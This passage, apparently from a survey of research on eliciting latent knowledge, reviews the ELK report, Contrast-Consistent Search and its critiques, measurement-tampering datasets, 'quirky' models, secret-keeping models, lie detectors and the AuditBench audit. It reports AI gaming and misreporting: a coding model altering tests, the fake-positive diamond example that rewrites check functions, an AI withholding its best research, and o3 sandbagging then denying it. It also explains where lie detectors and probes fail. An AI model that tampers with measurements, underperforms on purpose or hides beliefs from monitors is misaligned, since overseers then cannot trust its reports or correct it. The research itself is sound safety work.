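To make the difference precise, the report assumes that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for the contents of every point in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location. An honest reporter has to compute the person's variable from the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues call finding this correspondence "ontology identification". They expect real models to be messier, but see no reason why a method that works on messy models should fail on this simple one.

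### Counterexamples instead of scores

The report's first strategy is to rule out the human simulator with better training data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who watch the footage, and then write the correct labels. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get some of these cases wrong, but one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right. That reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned may take far more resources than training the predictor.

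The next group of strategies penalises the simulator for how it works. One strategy is to favour simpler reporters during training, because simulating a person's reasoning seems more complicated than looking up one fact. This fails if the predictor is so large and so unlike human thought that translating it is more complicated than simulating a person. Another strategy compares the reporter's answers across many situations and penalises inconsistencies. The counterexample is a dishonest reporter that has learned to give consistent answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to establish the truth, but they admit that this argument is far from watertight.

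Under the report's worst-case standard, a strategy succeeds only if it produces an honest reporter for every predictor that training could plausibly create. A benchmark can't establish this, because its score is an average over a fixed set of items and no dataset contains every possible predictor. A reporter could answer 9,999 of 10,000 test questions correctly, and the strategy would still fail if someone described one plausible predictor for which it produced a human simulator. The method therefore yields a growing list of counterexamples but no way to rank failed strategies by how badly they failed.

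The report also has no formal definition of knowledge, which a scoring rule would need. For a counterexample to count, the model must understand the question, give an answer that is plainly wrong, and know that it is wrong. People judge whether a case meets these conditions. Christiano and colleagues thought this was good enough for now, because every strategy so far had failed with little room for dispute.

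They thought this approach let them test many strategies on paper in the time one experiment would take, and study problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center's later work on the problem stayed theoretical.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

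Burns, Ye and colleagues asked a similar question about existing language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They looked for the answers to yes-or-no questions in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it reads a text. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe on these numbers without giving it any correct answers. Collin Burns, then at the University of California, Berkeley, led the weak-to-strong paper at OpenAI a year later.

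The method first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, one true and one false. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers then run the language model on both texts and record its activations.

The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations comes from one set of texts ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each "Yes" text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. If one of the recorded numbers is always about five points higher after "Yes", this removes the five-point gap but keeps the differences among texts with the same ending.

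The probe then multiplies each remaining number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

Here *p*(*x*⁺) is the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*(*x*⁻) the probability for the "No" text. The first term measures consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second measures confidence and is small only if the probe gives at least one of the texts a very low probability.

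Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text about cats 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. The probe's final answer averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.85. The table compares this probe with four others.

| *p* ("Yes" text) | *p* ("No" text) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
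|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The second and third rows show why the loss needs both terms. A probe that always answers 0.5 has no consistency penalty, and one that always answers 0 has no confidence penalty.

The last row is a problem because a probe that denies that cats are mammals has the same loss as the probe in the first row. Minimizing the loss can separate the questions into two groups, but it doesn't identify which group has the answer "yes". For the published results, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test questions. They described a way to choose without labels, using statements joined by "and", but did not rely on it in the evaluation. The published accuracy therefore depends slightly on the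 correct answers, and it can't fall below 50% on any one test.

### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering review sentiment, text topic, logical inference, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, trained the probe on 60% of them and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with about nine wordings of each task.

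The baseline was zero-shot prompting, or asking the model without showing it any solved examples. Burns and colleagues adjusted the baseline so that the model chose each of the two answers equally often, which raised its accuracy by about five points. The ceiling was a simple classifier trained on the same activations, with the correct answers as labels. The table leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

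| Model | Zero-shot prompting | CCS | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS closed about 24% of the gap between prompting and the ceiling. Most of the gain came from T5, and without it the average improvement would have been less than two points. But CCS didn't use the model's own answers, so even matching their accuracy was notable. It was also less sensitive to the wording of the task, varying about half as much as prompting.

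In the test closest to the ELK report, Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers before each prompt to push the model toward answering wrongly. Most models were hardly affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of the CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They presented this as early evidence that a probe can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong.

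Two details weaken that evidence. The model behaved much the same after a series of correct answers, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt format and not from imitating errors. The result also depended on where the researchers placed the probe. When they used activations from the part of the model that writes the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the model's own answers. They did not test CCS on models that lie, because they knew of no suitable test. Later work, such as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), built such tests by training models to give false answers.

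### Other features with the same loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy it perfectly. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse whenever the number is odd. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so this probe would get it right, but only by coincidence. Both terms of the probe's loss are zero for every question, so its loss is lower than that of the sensible probe in the example above.

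Farquhar and colleagues also proved that any probe can be made to follow an arbitrary rule without changing its loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with the rule, one replaces both of its probabilities *p* with 1 − *p*. The proof uses a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favours low probabilities.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that training might not find them. A simple probe can't count letters unless something in the activations already reflects the count. The feature that training finds depends on what stands out in the activations, and the loss gives no reason to expect that feature to be truth.

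Farquhar and colleagues at Google tested what the probe finds, using DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and positive and negative film reviews. In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted perfectly which word ended the prompt. These probes differed from the others only in the random numbers used to start training.

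A more realistic version of the experiment inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, who was randomly made to call a review positive or negative. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's sentiment. The same happened with a model trained to follow instructions, but the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and explained that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given on texts about companies, though they were accurate on other topics. Two simpler methods of grouping the activations mostly still gave the correct topic, so the problem was less widespread than when the prompt stated her opinion.

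The probe's behavior in the Alice experiments resembles the human simulator from the ELK report, but the experiments don't prove that the probe found a representation of somebody's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second experiment may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the prompt. Either way, it missed the answer it was supposed to find. The ELK report predicted this kind of failure in its counterexample to consistency checks, in which something other than the truth passes the check.

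### What the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method with no consistency condition. It subtracts one set of activations in each pair from the other and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. They took this as a sign that truth stands out in the activations. In May 2023 Scott Emmons concluded instead that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs and that the loss adds little. Farquhar and colleagues largely confirmed this, and found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

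In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) reported that even probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better of two readings helps these probes, since one that is right only 25% of the time is then counted as right 75% of the time. Roger still found the research direction promising but thought people had "got a bit carried away" with the results.

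Burns had addressed the possibility of other truth-like features a year before the DeepMind paper. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), he wrote that CCS might well find "what a human would say" in a future superhuman model. He thought such a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and then pick out the model's own belief. For example, on a question too hard for any human, the feature for human opinion should be close to 50%, while the model's belief should be confident. Burns credited this idea to Beth Barnes.

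Farquhar and colleagues disagree about the number of features. They argue that there could be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Burns's test also fails on questions that people answer confidently and wrongly, because both features are then confident. The disagreement is about what future models will represent, so experiments on the models of 2022 and 2023 could not settle it. The DeepMind researchers had been keen to use CCS. After their experiments, they thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and about 70% likely that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general.

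A probe can beat the model's own answers without having found hidden knowledge. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and colleagues traced much of the difference to calibration. A probe trained on many examples learns a threshold between yes and no, while a model answering a single prompt has no such set of examples to calibrate its threshold. In the original CCS experiments, balancing the model's answers raised accuracy by about as much as CCS then added, which fits this explanation.

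*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method. It notes that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference, and that the next most prominent one may not be the truth. It therefore sorts the examples into clusters and subtracts an average within each cluster. If Alice's opinion separates the clusters, this removes her opinion just as the original step removed the "Yes" and "No" endings. The repair works only for features that divide the examples into distinct groups.

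### How the probe changed the problem

Burns and colleagues acknowledged the main difference between their work and the ELK report, which is that the report treats eliciting knowledge as a worst-case theoretical problem, while they treated it as an empirical problem on which current models allow progress. They therefore judged CCS by its average accuracy. A method that is right 71% of the time is then an advance on one that is right 67% of the time, and the failure of CCS on RoBERTa only lowers its average slightly. Under the report's worst-case standard, that failure would have been enough to reject CCS.

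The datasets also replaced facts that nobody can verify with facts that people had already labelled. Nearly everyone who reads a film review can tell whether it is positive. On such questions, a probe that finds the truth and a probe that finds what a person would say give almost the same answers, so high accuracy can't show which of the two a method has found. The simple situations used to train the reporter in the ELK report have the same weakness.

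The third change replaced superhuman systems with language models released between 2019 and 2021. These models had learned to predict human writing and seldom had information about the test questions that people lacked. They may have had no beliefs separate from their predictions of what people would write, in which case a direct translator would have had nothing to translate. Burns and colleagues avoided the question of what a model knows by assuming only that a classifier trained on the correct answers could read them from the activations. An experimenter can check this assumption, but it is much weaker than knowledge in the report's sense, because activations can contain information that the model doesn't use.

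CCS addressed one part of the original problem. The reporter in the original report learns from human labels, so training rewards it for copying human errors. CCS uses no labels, so it has no label errors to copy, and it runs the same way whether or not people know the answers. This was the main argument for expecting it to work on future models. But it removes only one cause of human simulation, because a model trained on human text may represent human opinion more prominently than anything else.

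### Unsupervised elicitation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use "unsupervised elicitation" for methods that draw out a model's abilities without labels, whether or not they use a probe. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced one that works with the model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can each predict from the others. The method matched or exceeded training on human labels for several models and kinds of task, including training a general-purpose assistant. The paper describes the approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor.

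This is a much stronger result than a four-point gain over prompting, but it comes from tasks for which human labels exist. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods under conditions closer to those where people would need them. It compared CCS, PCA, random probes and several ways of prompting on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, using datasets built around three difficulties.

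The first difficulty, which Farquhar and colleagues had already found, was the presence of prominent features other than truth. Adding flattery of the user to solutions of school mathematics problems, or changing their punctuation or tense, made the methods less accurate, and the most prominent features reduced accuracy the most. Even without artificial additions, most methods separated a dataset of political claims by political leaning instead of truth, although the question in the prompt was clearly about truth.

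The second difficulty was imbalanced data. Somebody looking for rare misconduct may have thousands of harmless examples and no harmful ones, so a method that divides examples into two groups may divide them by something irrelevant. Canavan and colleagues trained unsupervised methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. The methods did badly even with equal numbers of safe and unsafe sequences, partly because they picked up on features such as length, and often did worse as the imbalance grew.

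For the third difficulty, the researchers mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but many methods were at least as confident about the opinions. One prompting method, which repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples, marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Some other methods learned only to distinguish mathematics from politics. The confidence term in CCS encourages overconfidence about the opinions because it penalises the probe for answering 50%, even when that is the right answer.

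Combining several probes, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three difficulties. The comparison left out methods that fine-tune the model and used a less compute-intensive variant of the 2025 label search, so it doesn't show how well the strongest methods would do. The accompanying paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), warns that failures could go unnoticed in real use because nobody would have correct answers to check against.

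Researchers still use the report's distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. In deployment, it tells the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The method is meant to teach the model how its answers should change as the evaluator improves, so that it can continue the trend beyond any evaluator used in training. One of the report's counterexamples still applies, because the model might instead learn to satisfy an exceptionally thorough human, who would still miss anything humans cannot understand.

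### Dates up to the first score

The Alignment Research Center published the proposal in December 2021. Models capable enough for the version that Burns and colleagues tested already existed, since all six they used date from 2019 to 2021. The problem in the Center's report requires a model that knows important things people can't find out, and it is doubtful that any model of the time qualified. Burns and colleagues reported the first score in December 2022, along with a prompting baseline and a ceiling. The datasets were older, and researchers had trained simple probes on activations since at least 2016.

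Other groups responded within months. Roger's post appeared in March 2023 and Emmons's in May, and by the end of the year Google DeepMind and several academic groups had published experiments. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Burns and colleagues' paper for 2023. The experiment took few resources to run and its code was public, so the quick response fits the measurability explanation, although much of that response was evidence that the method did not work as described.

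The delay before the score is harder to attribute to measurement or to capability, because models, datasets and probes all existed when the report appeared. Burns and colleagues chose to accept an average-case version of the problem, and contributed a method that worked well enough on it to be worth criticising. Their score measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so it could not show whether a probe is also accurate on questions that people cannot answer, which was the original purpose of eliciting latent knowledge.

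## Test sets for models whose outputs are known to be wrong

A probe that does well on ordinary true and false sentences may only be tracking the model's output, which usually agrees with the truth. Only questions the model gets wrong can show whether the probe tracks the output or the truth, but on an ordinary dataset the model usually makes errors because it doesn't know the answer. A test of eliciting latent knowledge therefore needs cases in which the model represents the right answer but outputs a wrong one.

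In 2023 two groups deliberately built cases in which a model's outputs were known to be wrong. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to predict measurements that were sometimes false (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*). Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appeared in the question (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*).

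### A diamond in Python

Measurement tampering means making the measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. For example, a coding model that earns rewards for passing tests might alter the tests. Roger and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research built datasets in which each item has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden ground truth. In the trusted part, the situations are simple and the measurements are always right, while in the untrusted part the measurements may be wrong. An untrusted item whose measurements are all positive is either a real positive, where the outcome occurred, or a fake positive, where it didn't. The task is to tell the two apart without any ground truth for the untrusted part.

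One dataset represents the ELK report's vault as a Python list that contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code that can change the list. Three checks then test whether the shiniest item has a shine of 5, whether the hardest has a hardness of 5, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The ground truth is whether the diamond is still in the list.

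In one real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list and the robber removes the last item. The robber gets the glass, the diamond stays, and all three checks pass. In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list and rewrites two of the vault's functions so that one always reports a shine of 5 and the other always prints "Diamond". The robber again removes the last item, which this time is the diamond. The rock passes the hardness check, and the rewritten functions make the other two checks pass.

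The researchers generated these programs from 105 handwritten templates. They made eight versions of the dataset, each with 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40% were real positives and 10% fake positives. The other three datasets are less tidy:

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | 3,825 |
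| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Whether an edited version has three features that the condition should trigger | 5,313 |
| Function correctness | A short program is correct | Whether it passes each of its tests | 113,560 |

### Two ways to detect tampering

Both main techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. To predict them well, the model may have to infer whether the diamond is still there and whether anything has interfered with the measurements.

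Probing for evidence of tampering uses failed tampering attempts. For example, if the diamond is gone and the code fakes its shine but not its hardness, the measurements disagree. The researchers train a probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones. They then apply it to untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, hoping that successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.

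In exclusion fine-tuning, the model predicts each measurement separately and also predicts whether all of them will be positive. The researchers train the individual predictions on all the data, but they leave untrusted examples with all-positive measurements out of the training for the combined prediction, because either the diamond or tampering could explain those results. Without these examples, the model should learn to connect the combined prediction to the diamond and not to signs of tampering.

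The metric is AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the same model's activations with ground-truth labels.

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, both better than simple baselines. Roger and colleagues describe the gap to the ground-truth probe inconsistently, writing in one place that no technique came close and in another that four techniques nearly matched it. The other datasets were harder. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best among the other techniques but remained far behind the ground-truth probe, which was almost perfect. That technique also beat the baselines on text properties. On function correctness, no technique improved on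 the simplest baselines, and even the ground-truth probe did poorly.

Some follow-up tests make the good diamond results less impressive. When the researchers replaced the Python keywords with arbitrary letters, the scores hardly changed, so the detectors may have relied more on patterns in the generated data than on understanding the code. The explanation for exclusion fine-tuning also looks doubtful, because a simpler version that left untrusted positives out of training scored 0.90. In another variant, the stories included whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the tampering probe failed. It may have learned to detect whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether any had occurred, like the human simulator in the ELK report, which answers with what people would believe.

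### Tasks without good measurements

Probing for evidence of tampering needs several measurements that can disagree. Critics have objected that robust, redundant measurements may not exist for important tasks. Roger and colleagues concede that some things may be too hard or expensive to measure this way, and that overseers can use only short-term outcomes. One of their examples is an AI system that does alignment research. If people can recognise good research only after it leads to a full solution, no set of measurements will reveal that the system is withholding its best work.

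A power plant is an easier case because operators can check in several ways whether it generates electricity or buys and resells it. But one reader pointed out that the system running the plant could cause harm elsewhere, and that people can monitor only a small part of the world. The researchers replied that harm requiring many actions would probably affect something measurable along the way. They treated a sudden escape as a separate problem.

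The approach therefore covers only part of the problem described in the ELK report. Roger and colleagues consider this part especially important and tractable, because failed tampering may leave traces that other kinds of hidden knowledge would not.

### Alice and Bob

In the measurement tampering datasets, the model may not know the truth. Mallen and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the University of Washington, made it more likely that the model does by training it to give correct answers as well as wrong ones. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in a question and follows a rule that produces systematic errors when "Bob" appears. For example, when "Bob" appears in an addition problem, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In questions about capitals, it says a city is the capital of a region if it is the region's largest city. The researchers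 trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

They trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's wrong answers, whereas one that had found the truth would still give correct ones. For a harder test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates a case where people can check only easy answers and the model is untruthful about hard ones.

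Mallen and colleagues report the performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from AUROC instead of accuracy. The floor is how well a probe trained to predict Bob's answers identifies true statements in Bob's questions. The ceiling is how well a probe trained on correct answers identifies them in Alice's questions. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. On questions harder than its training questions, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

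The best probe was supervised and learned from correct answers to Alice's easy questions. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the unsupervised method from 2022, closed 54% of the gap when trained on the same easy questions. CCS needs no labels, so Mallen and colleagues could also train it on all the questions, but it then closed only 15%. CCS was also sensitive to wording. With one of the models, mixing differently worded questions reduced the share of the gap it closed from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

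The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers their outputs sometimes matched Bob's answers instead of the correct ones, so people using a supervised probe have to choose the layer carefully. Results also differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On science questions, the best probe closed only 40% of the gap.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model was behaving like Bob by flagging activations that looked unusual compared with those on Alice's easy questions. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were detecting only the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested the detectors on names missing from the trusted data. Detection became harder, or at least no easier, on nearly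 every dataset.

The new results depended heavily on the model and the task. On addition, detectors averaged 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for another. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 for the first model but 0.49 for the second, which is about the same as guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks. This weakens the 0.95 result but not the 89%, because a probe can't get the right answer just by detecting that a question mentions Bob.

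### Models that keep secrets

In 2025 researchers began to train models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three families of these models. Models in the first family hint at a secret word without saying it, and those in the second follow a coded instruction that they won't disclose. Those in the third assume that the user is a woman or, in another version, a man, but deny knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acting as an auditor tries to guess the secret.

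The most effective techniques used the model's text rather than its activations. In one, the researchers write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they have the model write the user's next message, where it may not apply its training to keep the secret. With these techniques, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but less often for the secret word. Methods based on activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to refuse a direct question without activating its knowledge of the secret, in which case a probe would not detect that knowledge.

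### Lie detectors on trained liars

Lie detection is closer to the original ELK problem, because the detector has to judge whether a model believes its own statement. By early 2025, detectors seemed to do this well when researchers had instructed the model to lie. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Later that year, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, which includes models instructed to lie and models trained to lie. Existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings.

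Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked whether such failures were due to the detectors. All three worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Irving had led the 2018 debate proposal. They defined a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. They surveyed seven families of models trained to conceal something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

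They then trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only the examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. In one of these models, the hidden belief is that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, it uses feminine forms. When asked directly, it reasons that it should deny knowing the user's gender, and does so. On tasks unlike those in training, the researchers' gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. By comparison, the earlier model from Cywiński and colleagues, which was supposed to assume the user was a woman, assumed a man 23% of the time.

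For comparison, they also instructed ordinary models to lie when answering trivia questions, using 64 different prompts. The table shows median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
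|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe applied after asking the model whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on trained lies. The first probe did worse partly because of its cutoff. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the cutoff chosen on other data no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how the original code set the cutoff. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught in the probe's original result from at least 96% to 73.2%.

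Training explains only part of the decline. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, the first and third detectors also performed near chance, so they seem to be bad at detecting this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The second detector still scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training did make the lie harder for it to detect.

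A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed what the tested model believed. It would lose this advantage if the tested model's reasoning concealed the lies too.

More encouragingly, across 31 models that the researchers instructed to lie, detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Even so, the best detector that didn't read the reasoning reached only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the stronger models. Suppose a detector catches 91% of lies and correctly passes 91% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers are lies, it catches 91 of them but also flags 891 honest answers, so only about one flagged answer in eleven is a lie. Such a detector may help an auditor decide which answers to check, but it can't support a confident claim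 about what a model believes.

### Auditing for hidden behaviour

Auditing benchmarks require an investigator to find what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

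The investigator was an AI agent that questioned the target model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% by using another model to write many different opening texts, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and one meant to push the target model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

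The results depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. It helped only modestly on models trained on conversations, and the advantage largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools revealed useful evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent, which sometimes ignored the tools or failed to draw the right conclusion.

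AuditBench requires less certainty about a model's beliefs than a lie-detection test does, because the researchers checked that every model displayed its behaviour and the agent only had to identify that behaviour. This makes it a weaker test of ELK, since an agent can notice that a model flatters people without learning anything about what the model knows.

### Does planted knowledge resemble hidden knowledge?

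All these test sets are open to the same objection. Researchers know what the model is hiding because they trained it to hide it, and a model that learns to hide something on its own may represent it quite differently.

Planted knowledge may be too easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues first trained two of their secret-keeping model families almost entirely on conversations related to the secrets. This biased the models' activations towards the secrets and, for the secret-word model, made methods that read activations unrealistically effective. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation. The large difference in AuditBench between training on documents and training on conversations also suggests that detection scores partly reflect the training recipe. Cywiński and colleagues expect that a secret that emerged over long, complicated training might be spread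 more widely through the model and therefore be harder to extract.

If training produced only a reflex, even a good detector could score poorly, because the model has no hidden belief to find. A good score also doesn't show that a detector would work on a real liar. Cooney and colleagues tested whether the belief affects unrelated tasks, which reduces the uncertainty about whether the model holds it. But proving that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so the test sets can only include lies that researchers already have some way to detect, and these may not include the most dangerous ones.

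Before AuditBench's models were trained not to confess their planted behaviours, they often admitted to them when asked, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as a sign that the models were aware of them. However, most of the test sets don't reproduce the pressure to evade detectors that is part of the real problem. Roger and colleagues suggested training a system with rewards for tampering and then testing whether detection still works. Cooney and colleagues likewise want one team to train lying models to evade another team's detectors.

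Naturally occurring cases would avoid the artificial training, but they lack a reliable ground truth because researchers can't check what the model believed at the time. Cywiński and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately underperformed and then denied it. Such cases make the problem more pressing, but they are hard to turn into a benchmark.

### When the scores appeared

The first usable scores for models whose outputs departed from the truth came with the measurement tampering datasets in August 2023 and the quirky models in December 2023, 20 and 24 months after the ELK report. Part of this work had to wait for a more capable model, because GPT-4, released in March 2023, wrote the stories and supplied their ground truth. Limited model capability doesn't explain the delay for the diamond dataset, which needed only a model with 350 million parameters, or for the quirky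 models, the smallest of which had 410 million.

Few researchers competed directly on the two benchmarks. Researchers cited the measurement tampering datasets but seem to have published few new scores on them. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI worked on both the paper that introduced the quirky datasets and the 2025 paper that reused them, so the reuse came partly from the same group. More researchers took up this kind of work in 2025 and 2026, mostly using new test sets for lying, secrets and hidden behaviour. In November 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used conversations from Liars' Bench to test whether probes trained on one kind of lie could detect others, and *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cited the AI Security Institute's published data.

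This order counts against the idea that measurement alone revived the work, because usable scores existed for more than a year before the wider activity began. By then, stronger models had given researchers practical reasons to look for deception. Cywiński and colleagues motivated their benchmark with reports of current models withholding information, whereas the ELK report relied on a hypothetical system.

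## Process supervision: labelling the steps of mathematical reasoning

Researchers use probes and lie detectors to look for knowledge that a model has but does not report. Ought hoped to depend less on such methods by building AI systems out of steps that people understand. Its April 2022 essay describes work on eliciting latent knowledge as complementary to this approach, but argues that less depends on that work as people get better at dividing up tasks.

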